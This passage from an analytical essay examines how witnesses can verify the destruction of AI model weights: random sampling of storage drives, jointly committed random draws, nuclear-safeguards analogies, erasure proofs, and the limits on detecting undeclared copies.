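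The same arithmetic applies to checks on AI training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether a verifier could catch a partly faked training run by repeating ten randomly chosen segments of it. When a tenth of the run was fake, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the runs would pass. In the tests, 31% to 49% passed, depending on the type of model. For one type, 22 of 45 faked runs passed, 21 of them because none of the ten chosen segments was fake.

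The other run passed because the verifier checked a partly faked segment and failed to recognize it. In *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) calculate the chance of selecting a defective item separately from the chance of identifying it. If a check recognizes a bad drive only half the time, 2,590 checks have about a 75% chance of exposing at least one of ten bad drives, not 95%. If the custodian copied the weights onto the replacement drives, the witnesses will never discover the substitution by reading the drives' contents, however many they check.

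A 95% chance of detection also doesn't mean that the witnesses can be 95% sure that the custodian is honest after a clean result. Suppose they initially think the custodian is equally likely to be honest or to have replaced ten drives. After 300 clean checks, the probability of cheating falls from 50% to 42%. It takes about 2,590 clean checks to reduce it to 5%.

### One drive can hold the whole model

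Sampling works best when cheating requires many items. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes random inspections of AI chips to detect forbidden training runs. For an owner with 100,000 chips, it calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that needs about 4,000 chips for a year. If the run needed only ten chips, the same chance would require about 24,300 inspections.

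Inspectors can detect a large violation by checking a tiny share of the items. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the example of a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, in which a serious violation takes at least 10,000 of them. Inspectors could detect it with 90% probability by examining up to 580,000 chips a year, or about 0.02% of the total. To find a single bad drive among 10,000 with the same probability, witnesses would have to check 90% of the drives.

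A custodian needs to save only one drive if it can hold the 4-bit version, which takes up 0.5 TB. If all the flash drives held 64 GB, the custodian would have to save at least eight, and about 3,120 checks would give the witnesses a 95% chance of finding a substitute. Saving extra drives with parity pieces would protect the file against damage but also give the witnesses more substitutes to find.

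The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) cautions in its guidance on inspecting plants that sampling can show, with a known level of confidence, that an infestation is below some limit, but can never prove that a pest is absent. Similarly, 300 clean checks would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 of the flash drives are bad. That might satisfy a company disposing of old laptops, but 99 missing drives could hold 99 copies of the model.

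The witnesses should therefore read every drive large enough to hold the weights, if they can. If each check takes ten minutes, including the time to connect and unlock the drive, checking 10,000 drives would take 1,667 hours. Ten readers working eight hours a day could finish in about 21 days. That is a small effort compared with negotiating the agreement. The custodian is about to destroy all the drives anyway, so the witnesses need not sample to avoid damaging them, as factories often do with products that testing ruins.

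Sampling is still useful for checks that would take far longer, such as opening drives to identify every chip or examining residue under a microscope. Small drives can also get fewer checks, because the custodian would have to hold back more of them to keep the weights.

### What happens when the custodian chooses

The formula holds only if every drive is equally likely to be in the sample. A custodian who picks the sample and knows which ten drives are bad can leave them out every time. Even if the custodian let the witnesses check 9,990 drives, the chance of finding a bad one would be zero.

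The custodian can influence the sample without picking each drive. They might say that one room is closed for repairs, or that drives on the upper shelves are hard to reach, and let the witnesses choose freely among the rest. Witnesses who pick by hand may also fall into habits, such as taking drives near the door, and the custodian could learn these habits by watching.

The custodian can weaken even a fair draw by padding the list. Suppose the two sides agree to check 2,590 drives from a list of 10,000, and the custodian then adds 10,000 ordinary drives from another office. The chance of finding at least one of the ten bad drives falls from 95% to 75%. The agreement should therefore set the sample size as a fraction of the list, or calculate it after the custodian has fixed the list.

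### A draw that neither side controls

The custodian may reasonably object to letting the witnesses pick, because a witness from a rival state might go straight for the drives most likely to hold military secrets. A joint random draw deals with both sides' concerns:

1. The custodian completes the list of devices, with their serial numbers, and publishes a hash of the whole list.
2. The two sides agree on the number of checks and on the exact calculation that will pick the devices.
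3. Each side generates a random 256-bit number, keeps it secret and publishes its hash.
4. After both hashes are public, each side reveals its number, and the other confirms that it matches the hash.
5. Both sides combine the hash of the list with the two numbers and hash the result. This gives the seed for the draw.
6. For every device, they hash the seed together with the serial number. They sort the results and check the 300 devices with the lowest values.

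Anyone who has the list and the two numbers can repeat the last two steps on a laptop in less than a second. Each side should use its own software and compare the results.

Publishing the hashes first stops either side from choosing its number after seeing the other's. Without this step, a custodian who went second could try different numbers until the sample missed the bad drives. With ten bad drives and 2,590 checks, about one sample in 20 misses them all, so about 20 attempts would usually be enough. A computer can make millions of attempts per second, so a larger sample would help little unless the witnesses checked nearly every drive.

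The numbers must be long as well as random. If the witnesses chose a four-digit number, the custodian could hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the one that matched. Anyone who distrusts computers can roll an ordinary die 100 times, which gives slightly more than 256 bits of randomness. ISO's *Random sampling and randomization procedures* (2009) documents methods for organizations that must show they drew a sample at random.

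The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one side's number was random and stayed secret until everyone had published their hashes. Each witness can therefore contribute a number and trust the draw without having to trust anyone else in the room.

The fourth step still has a weakness. If the witnesses reveal their number first, the custodian can privately work out the sample and, if they don't like it, claim to have lost their own number. The custodian should therefore reveal first. The witnesses could then refuse to reveal theirs, so each side should leave a sealed copy of its number with a third party. The agreement should also say that the witnesses check every device if the custodian's number is unavailable. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* treats a refusal to cooperate with verification as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

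### When to hold the draw

The witnesses should draw the sample after they have sealed the storage area and matched every serial number, and then start checking immediately. If the custodian learned a day early which drives were in the sample and could still enter the room, they would not need to return all ten original drives. They could return only the ones in the sample and remove them again after they passed the check.

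The witnesses should decide which drives to open only after the operator has laid out a batch at the grinder and scanned it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of draws is revealed bit by bit, a cheating custodian knows after the last draw that nobody will check the remaining drives. If the witnesses planned to open 300 flash drives over two days and had opened the last one by noon on the second day, the custodian could safely feed in dummies all afternoon.

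The witnesses can avoid this in two easy ways. They can open three drives from every batch of 100, or, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, they can give each item the same independent chance of being checked. With a 3% chance per drive, they would usually open between 265 and 335 drives in total. For either method, each side can publish the hashes of 100 secret numbers on the first morning, then reveal one number for each batch.

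The same rule applies to the residue. The custodian's staff should not know which trays will go to the laboratory until the grinder has finished the batch and the witnesses have spread out the debris.

### Drives that go missing after the draw

If the draw picks drive 4,217 and the custodian says nobody can find it, the witnesses should record it as bad and must not accept the next drive on the list as a replacement. Otherwise, the custodian could keep each bad drive out of the sample by claiming it was lost.

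An innocent explanation for a missing drive is unlikely, because the witnesses have already scanned every drive and sealed the room. Also, if just one of the 10,000 drives had gone missing by accident, a sample of 300 would include it only 3% of the time.

Broken drives are harder to judge, since some drives really do fail. If 1% of the flash drives were broken, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The custodian should test the drives and declare the broken ones before the draw, so the witnesses can examine them as a separate group. If a supposedly working drive fails after the draw, the witnesses should open it and try to read the memory chips directly. They should count it as bad if the chips are missing or unreadable, unless the two sides agreed in advance on an allowance for ordinary failures.

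The agreement should also say what happens after the witnesses find a bad drive. One bad drive in a sample of 300 suggests around 33 in the whole group, so the sensible response is to stop the destruction and check every remaining device, rather than replace that one drive and carry on.

### Cost and secrecy

A custodian can have honest reasons to want fewer checks, because each check takes staff time and lets outsiders see a little of the data. If the blocks are small, the witnesses would see only a tiny part of the weights, but the drives may also hold customers' records or other models that the agreement does not cover.

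The custodian should raise these problems before the draw. For example, they could list the drives that hold medical records and propose checking them with the machine that displays only "match" or "no match". The witnesses can't trust an exemption requested after the draw, because the custodian could request one for every bad drive drawn.

Custodians may also not want inspectors walking through a data center. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral inspection site instead. The same could work for storage devices if a witness stays with each one on the way. At the site, the witnesses would confirm that each device has the serial number they asked for, which also shows that the custodian still has it.

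### How nuclear inspectors sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long used random sampling to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator gives the inspectors a list of everything in stock, and the inspectors choose which items to measure. Some lists have several levels. An operator may first list boxes of nuclear fuel, and inspectors then ask for the contents only of the boxes they select. Witnesses could treat sealed crates of flash drives in the same way.

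Inspectors calculate the sample size from a "significant quantity" of material. For low-enriched uranium, this is 75 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors aim for a 50% chance of detecting its diversion within a year (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*). In an example by Bevill and colleagues, a cylinder of enriched uranium holds 60 kg of uranium-235, so a thief would have to tamper with at least two to get a significant quantity, whereas a thief of model weights may need only one device.

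Bevill and colleagues assume that a cheat will choose whichever plan is hardest to detect. In their hypothetical enrichment plant, inspectors take separate samples of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. The cheat does best by taking almost everything from one enriched cylinder and making up the difference from the depleted stock, which gives the inspectors an 11.2% chance of detecting it. A cheating custodian would likewise look for the type of device least likely to be checked. If the witnesses checked 20% of the hard disks but 3% of the flash drives, the custodian would keep a flash drive. All devices that can hold the whole model should therefore have the same chance of being checked, whatever their type.

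Nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. In a "mailbox" system, the operator sends a daily declaration to a secure computer and keeps the declared items on site for an agreed time. The operator doesn't know whether inspectors will come to check that day's declaration. The IAEA typically gives less than 24 or 48 hours' notice, and operators normally hold the items for one to three working days. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a trial of this approach at a plant that makes nuclear fuel.

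Boyer and colleagues apply the sampling formula to days instead of items. An operator secretly using a fifth of a plant's capacity would need 19 days to produce a significant quantity. If the operator could choose those days from the 351 outside the main annual inspection, 13 random visits would have about a 50% chance of catching the production under way.

A 50% chance of detecting cheating is more useful to nuclear inspectors than to witnesses. The inspectors return every year, so a state that cheated for five years would have only about a 3% chance of escaping detection every time. The witnesses at the example site get one opportunity, because no drives are left to check once the grinder has finished.

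### A court-approved sample that anyone can recompute

In August 2026, a US federal court approved two agreements on sampling in a copyright lawsuit that Disney and other studios had brought against Midjourney, an AI image generator. The studios wanted evidence of how often users had generated their characters, but there were far too many images to hand over. Twigger, in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, describes the method in detail:

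1. Midjourney searches its database for keywords linked to a character. Each match is a "job", meaning a user's request and the resulting images or video.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of each job's identification number.
3. It sorts the hashes and gives the studios the 385 jobs with the lowest ones.
4. It also provides a signed statement that it followed the method, and a list of every matching identification number with its hash.

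The studios can sort the list themselves to confirm that they received the right 385 jobs. They also learn how many jobs matched in total, and if a job they know about is missing from the list, they can prove that the search missed it. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, another copyright case, the court ordered OpenAI to draw two simple random samples from its own logs. Such a sample is fair if the company draws it honestly, but the other side can't repeat the draw without the random numbers the company used. Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs in the litigation against OpenAI, and concludes that a small sample that the other side can verify can be worth more than a large one.

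Witnesses could copy the published list and the sorting of hashes, but should not copy the rest of the method unchanged. As Twigger describes it, the draw uses only existing identification numbers and a public function, so Midjourney could have worked out the sample before compiling the list, although Twigger argues that it cannot steer the draw. Removing inconvenient jobs would have been risky in a lawsuit, where the studios had their own evidence and a Midjourney employee had to sign the statement. At the example site, though, a custodian could hash the serial numbers in advance, find the 9,700 flash drives that nobody would check, and replace only those. Adding the secret numbers from both sides prevents this.

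The figure of 385 is also unsuitable. It comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within five points at 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384.2

This works well for telling whether 60% or 70% of the jobs show a character, but Twigger warns that it works poorly for anything rare. If ten of the 10,000 flash drives were bad, checking 385 would find at least one of them about 32% of the time. With only one bad drive, the chance of finding it would be about 4%.

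The agreement on Midjourney's public images also lets the studios ask for images from a particular job if they are no longer available online, even if the job was not in the sample. Witnesses should have a similar right to check a limited number of devices that look suspicious, such as a drive with scratched screws or a new label on an old case. These checks should be in addition to the random ones, because a careful custodian will make the bad drives look ordinary.

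## What can be learned about undeclared copies

If an engineer had copied the weights onto a pocket drive two years earlier and taken it home, none of the checks at the example site would detect it. The witnesses would still match all 12,600 serial numbers, find the same contents on the devices, watch every device go into the grinder or the furnace, and measure the same residue.

Undeclared copies can exist even when the custodian is honest. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that data may pass through several organizations, systems and storage media in its lifetime. Unless someone tracked all of them, the certificates show only which media the organization sanitized.

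Checking and destroying the declared devices can point to an undeclared copy if the custodian makes a mistake, such as handing over a blank drive instead of one that held the weights. A custodian who copied the weights and then handed over the genuine drives would leave no such clue.

### Why nobody can prove that a file is gone

A custodian can easily prove that they have a file, by producing whichever blocks the witnesses ask for. There is no corresponding test for not having it. Compare two custodians:

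1. The honest one hands over every device and cooperates with every test.
2. The dishonest one first copies the file to a device the witnesses don't know about, then does exactly the same.

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a custodian who has secretly kept a copy can pass any test of the declared devices that an honest custodian can pass.

Arms inspectors usually have something physical to measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they used radiation detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with software, which "leaves nothing to weigh or count".

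The argument about the two custodians assumes data can be copied and the dishonest custodian has storage that the witnesses don't know about. Computer scientists have worked out what becomes possible when one of these assumptions is false.

### Filling a device's memory

The provable deletion described earlier for security modules makes a device overwrite its whole memory with data it is sent. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed this kind of test for clearing malicious software from small devices, such as sensors, without physical access to them. In the simplest version, the device sends all the random data back instead of computing an answer from it. Because random data can't be compressed, this proof doesn't rely on any calculation being difficult. The paper also proposes a version that reduces traffic by having the device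 return only a short code. The last bits to arrive are the key for computing the code, so the device can't compute it early and discard the data.

As with the security modules, hidden memory or help from another computer would defeat the test. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that nobody has altered the hardware and that the device communicates only with the verifier, but witnesses cannot take either assumption for granted.

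Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, allow for a device that gets outside help, provided that its communication with the helper is relatively slow. The verifier times the device's replies. A helper in another building would answer too late, but an extra memory chip inside the drive's case might answer in time.

The method has so far worked on very small devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven versions on three microcontrollers with between 138 and 440 KB of memory. All were feasible, although slow devices could take several seconds. Some versions prove only partial erasure. One older design covers only 1/32 of the memory. In an example for the newer designs, the proof covers 90% of an 8 KB memory and uses 71 timed exchanges, and a cheating device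 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Gil-Pons and colleagues also note that these methods are not designed to stop a laboratory from recovering the old data.

Witnesses might use such a test on servers the custodian is allowed to keep. Grinding or burning the drives at the example site gives stronger evidence. Neither method reveals anything about a drive in another building. In principle, the witnesses could fill all of the custodian's storage with random data at once, leaving no room for the weights, but they would first have to find all of that storage.

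### Data that cannot be copied

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares encrypted data with a locked safe. Someone who never had the key can give up all access to the safe's contents by returning it. With an ordinary encrypted file, they could keep a copy and open it if they later obtained the key.

In general, quantum states cannot be copied. Broadbent and Islam use this fact to design a form of encryption in which the recipient, Bob, can prove to the sender, Alice, that he has deleted a message. Alice stores random bits in qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and prepares each qubit in one of two ways, called bases. Measuring a qubit in the basis Alice used gives the correct bit. Measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit.

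1. Alice scrambles the message using the bits she stored in the first basis. She sends Bob the scrambled message and all the qubits, but not the list of which basis she used for each.
2. To delete the message, Bob measures every qubit in the second basis and sends Alice the results.
3. Alice checks the results for the qubits she prepared in the second basis. Bob can get these right only by making measurements that destroy the bits stored in the first basis.
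4. Bob can no longer read the message, even if he later learns the key.

Bob must produce his proof before he receives the key. Otherwise, he could read the message without disturbing the qubits and still produce a convincing proof. The custodian of the example site has been running the model from ordinary drives, so it is too late to use this method there.

Protecting the 16-bit weights directly would also take at least one qubit per bit, or 16 trillion qubits. A company that only stored an encrypted backup and never ran the model could instead use the method to protect a short encryption key. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the method to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for the recipient, and to senders who use only ordinary communication. The method does not make an ordinary file impossible to copy.

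### Logs and purchases

Without proof that no copy exists, witnesses have to look for signs that someone made one. Network logs record when a machine sent data, how much it sent and to which address. The 2 TB file takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. A transfer of that size to an unfamiliar address would stand out, even if it were encrypted, because encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size. A custodian could make the copying harder to notice by sending 25 GB a day for 80 days or by hiding the file in a routine backup.

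Servers often keep a record of the external drives plugged into them, and backup software keeps a catalog of the tapes it has written. If the catalog lists 520 tapes and the custodian declared only 500, inspectors would have reason to ask about the other 20. The logs have to go back to the first checkpoint saved during training, but many organizations delete theirs after a few months. A custodian can also edit its own logs, though records held by an internet provider or a cloud company are harder to change.

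Much of this evidence may be on the disks the custodian is about to destroy. The witnesses should therefore copy the logs and catalogs, and finish studying them, before the grinder starts. Robert Kelley, who took part in weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, lists six lessons from them in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). The first is not to destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible.

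Purchase records are good for finding large-scale storage, such as an undeclared rack of drives or a second backup site. They probably won't reveal a single pocket drive bought in a shop, or a cloud account whose small fee is lost among a large company's bills.

### People who might talk

Interviews can reveal a copy that isn't recorded in any log, because an honest engineer may remember one that had been forgotten. The witnesses can question engineers separately about specific events, such as where the backups went during a move, and compare their answers with each other and with the records. This makes lying harder, because a dishonest engineer has to invent a story that matches everyone else's.

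Whistleblower programs let staff report an undeclared copy without being asked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective for a wide range of claims about AI. Baker and colleagues are less sure, partly because their effectiveness depends on the number of accomplices.

That number matters a great deal. If k people know about the copy, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it, then:

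chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88% when 20 people know, 41% when five know, and 10% when only one does. Training a large model in secret would take a sizeable team, but one person can copy a file and hide the drive. The case for relying on whistleblowers is therefore much weaker for hidden copies than for hidden training runs. These figures also assume that people decide independently, but a threat from the custodian could silence everyone at once.

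National intelligence agencies could look for undeclared copies without the custodian's permission by intercepting messages or recruiting someone inside the company. Baker and colleagues point out that the results are harder for other parties to check. An agency that says it has learned of a hidden copy may refuse to explain how.

### Watching the chips

A hidden copy is useful only when somebody runs it, which requires computers with enough memory. Help Net Security suggests monitoring computing resources because they leave a measurable footprint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips through their narrow supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Baker and colleagues also suggest devices that intercept data passing between chips and sensors that measure a data center's power use.

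However, Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Running a model takes far fewer. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so 25 of them can hold the 16-bit weights of the example model and seven can hold the 4-bit version. Running the model takes a little more memory than storing its weights, but one server with eight H100s, drawing about 10 kilowatts, could run the 4-bit version. An ordinary server with enough working memory could also run it slowly without AI chips.

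Monitoring could detect a custodian who offers the hidden model to millions of users, because that takes a lot of hardware. It would probably miss a small group running the model on one server, and would certainly miss a copy stored on a drive in a safe.

Restricting the data that leaves a building is more promising if it begins early enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes giving groups of AI chips external connections that are fast enough to send out text but too slow to join a training run spread over many sites. A slow connection would also delay theft of the weights. At 1 MB per second, sending the 2 TB file would take about 23 days, and sending the 4-bit version would take nearly six. The witnesses would still have to search everyone who left the building for drives.

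### How much a clean result should change a belief

Suppose the witnesses initially think there is a 20% chance that the custodian has a hidden copy. They then search offices, warehouses and cloud accounts, using a method that would find a copy half the time. They find nothing. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

chance of a copy after a clean result = p × m ÷ (p × m + (1 − p) × c)

Here p is the initial chance of a copy, m is the chance of a clean result if a copy exists, and c is the chance of a clean result if none does. The search never finds a copy that isn't there, so c is 1:

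0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 11%

Suppose that instead of searching, the witnesses watch the custodian destroy all 12,600 devices and see no irregularities. A custodian with a hidden copy would carry out the destruction just as well as an honest one, so m and c are both 1, and the probability stays at 20% however many devices are destroyed.

The table applies the same formula to other evidence. The detection rates are invented.

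| Evidence | Clean result if a copy exists | Clean result if none exists | Chance of a copy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless destruction of the declared devices | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Chip monitoring that would catch one copy in ten | 90% | 100% | 18% |
| No report from a whistleblower program | 70% | 98% | 15% |
| One search that would find a copy half the time | 50% | 100% | 11% |
| Two independent searches of that kind | 25% | 100% | 6% |

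With the whistleblower figures, which include a 2% chance of a false report, a report that a copy exists would raise the probability of one from 20% to 79%. That is strong enough evidence to justify a much more thorough investigation, whereas silence is only weak evidence that no copy exists.

Two searches are independent only if they could fail for different reasons. After a search of the offices, reading the network logs would add more evidence than searching the same offices again, because a copy that was elsewhere during the first search is probably still elsewhere.

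The witnesses also need a basis for claiming that a search would find a copy half the time. They could ask a third party to hide 20 test drives around the site and count how many the searchers find. A custodian with years to prepare would probably choose better hiding places, so the test would give an upper limit on the real detection rate. To lower the probability that a hidden copy exists from 20% to 1%, the witnesses would need searches that together find such a copy about 96% of the time, which is hard to believe when it could be anywhere in the world.

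People who start with different beliefs may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A rival state that initially put the chance of an undeclared copy at 60% would still put it at 43% after the search that lowered the witnesses' estimate to 11%. Kelley warns that other countries may not accept even a successful disarmament. By 2003, he writes, the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear program of any kind, but Iraq's cooperation did not prevent the invasion.

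### How inspectors checked South Africa's uranium

South Africa signed an agreement with the IAEA in September 1991 and gave it a list of the country's nuclear material the next month. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete. Witnesses who receive a list of drives from a custodian also face the question of whether it is complete.

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the investigation. The inspectors concentrated on the plants that had enriched uranium, meaning that they had raised the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. Enrichment separates uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it, so the amounts must balance:

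uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted remainder + losses

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If 990 kg comes out as depleted uranium with 0.3% uranium-235, that portion contains about 3 kg of uranium-235. Ignoring losses, the other 10 kg must contain about 4.1 kg. If the state declared a product containing only 3 kg of uranium-235, the inspectors would know to look for another 1.1 kg.

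The uranium balances for two plants showed apparent discrepancies. Poor bookkeeping could have explained them, because the plants' managers had placed little financial value on depleted uranium and had no formal program to control its measurement. The inspectors compared the balances with other evidence, including the hours the equipment was available, transfers between plants, and electricity use since 1980. They also analyzed uranium samples and visited sites across South Africa, including two that the IAEA itself had identified. The country withheld shipping documents to protect the identity of some suppliers.

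The IAEA was fortunate that many of the records still existed. The agreement required South Africa to keep them for only five years, but some were from the mid-1970s. In 1992 the agency reported finding no evidence that the list was incomplete.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the inspectors then made four more visits. They examined many thousands of operating records and substantially reduced the discrepancy at the plant that had produced highly enriched uranium. Their estimate of how much the plant could have made was consistent with the declared amount. In September 1993 the agency said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's balance was consistent, while work on the second plant continued.

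Between the two reports, South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh. It had dismantled them, melted down the enriched uranium and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation by September 6, 1991, ten days before the agreement took effect. Inspectors could therefore measure the uranium, although the list did not mention its history. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* states that the 1992 report mentioned no sign of a weapons program.

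In 1992 the inspectors had visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a metal building used for storage and as a workshop, took environmental samples, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. The 1993 report disclosed that South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests. It had abandoned the site in 1977, and neither report describes a test there. The inspectors' finding was correct as worded, but they had not learned what the site was for.

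The South African president announced the nuclear weapons program on March 24, 1993, one day after staff finished destroying most of the classified documents. Inspectors compared the surviving construction logs with lists of dismantled parts and found the identification numbers consistent. Kelley judges that accounting for the uranium was well within the IAEA's ability, but verifying the development and destruction of the weapons was not. The missing records made that verification especially difficult.

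### What uranium gave the inspectors that files do not

The IAEA could set an upper bound on how much undeclared uranium might exist, because a plant cannot produce more uranium-235 than it receives, and producing it takes equipment, electricity and time. If all the material from a plant is accounted for, no second stock from that plant can exist.

A similar calculation might show how many large models a data center could have trained, because training uses chips and electricity for months. It cannot set an upper limit on the number of copies, because copying uses so little electricity. A drive drawing 10 watts would use 30 watt-hours to copy the example model in three hours, about enough to run a laptop for an hour. Witnesses could account for all the electricity used in training and every drive on the site without detecting that copy.

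The inspectors' other methods apply better to model weights. Witnesses can compare records that different people kept for different purposes, ask to see places the custodian did not list, and return when they find an inconsistency. They should also word their conclusion as carefully as the IAEA did, and report that they found no evidence of another copy in their searches, because they cannot show that none exists.

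Checking for undeclared items may take years even when a state cooperates. By September 1993 the IAEA had sent 22 inspection missions to South Africa, which gave inspectors access to every facility they asked to visit. According to the Belfer Center, the IAEA's annual statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the states where the agency had found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

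### Stolen and published weights

An honest custodian may be wrong about the number of copies, because a thief could have broken into the network and copied the weights without the staff knowing. The agreement should therefore ask the custodian to declare every copy they know of and every security breach since training began. Interviews are of little use when nobody inside knows about the theft, so the witnesses would depend mostly on network and security logs.

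Sharing weights with trusted outsiders can also lead to undeclared copies. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA models. Within about a week, someone had posted a link that let anyone download the weights. Once strangers have the weights, the original custodian can destroy every device they own without making the model less available. The same is true if the developer published the weights deliberately. A download count gives only a rough idea of how many copies exist, because anyone who downloads the file can share it.

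The witnesses can search file-sharing networks for the hash of the published file, but this search will miss any copy in which even one byte has been changed. They can also prepare a test before the destruction by recording the model's answers to several hundred unusual questions and keeping the questions secret. If a suspicious service appears later, they can ask it the same questions. Very similar answers would suggest that it runs the original weights or a model closely derived from them. This test can't detect a copy that its owner uses only in private.

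### Making the model again

A custodian who has destroyed every copy of the weights can still train the model again if they kept the training data, the software and the settings. The new weights would differ from the old ones, but the new model might be just as capable.

Monitoring chips is much better at detecting this than at detecting a hidden copy. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the example model uses all its weights for every token and trains on 10 trillion tokens, this comes to:

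6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second, the training would take about 174 days. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so producing a million tokens with a hidden copy would take one 30-millionth of the computation needed to train the model again.

Distillation can restore some of the model's abilities more cheaply, because it requires only saved answers from the old model, not its weights. Ten billion tokens of answers take up roughly 40 GB as plain text. The custodian, or any customer who used the model heavily, may have saved them before the destruction. The new model may be worse than the original, especially on subjects the saved answers don't cover. An agreement that aims to eliminate a dangerous ability should therefore cover training data and large collections of answers as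 well as weights.

The inspectors in South Africa considered a weapon part beyond recovery only if, among other criteria, restoring it would be neither faster nor cheaper than designing or building a new one. By the same reasoning, a hidden copy of a model is worth at most what it would cost to make an equally capable model by other means. Progress in algorithms, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists among the main difficulties for verification, also makes retraining cheaper. A copy that would save the custodian tens of millions of dollars today may therefore be worth much less in a few years.

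A treaty that bans training a model as well as possessing it would give the custodian a stronger reason to hide a copy before witnesses arrive to watch the storage being destroyed. If inspectors monitor every large group of chips, the custodian cannot retrain the model without a high risk of discovery, so a hidden copy may be the only way to get it back.
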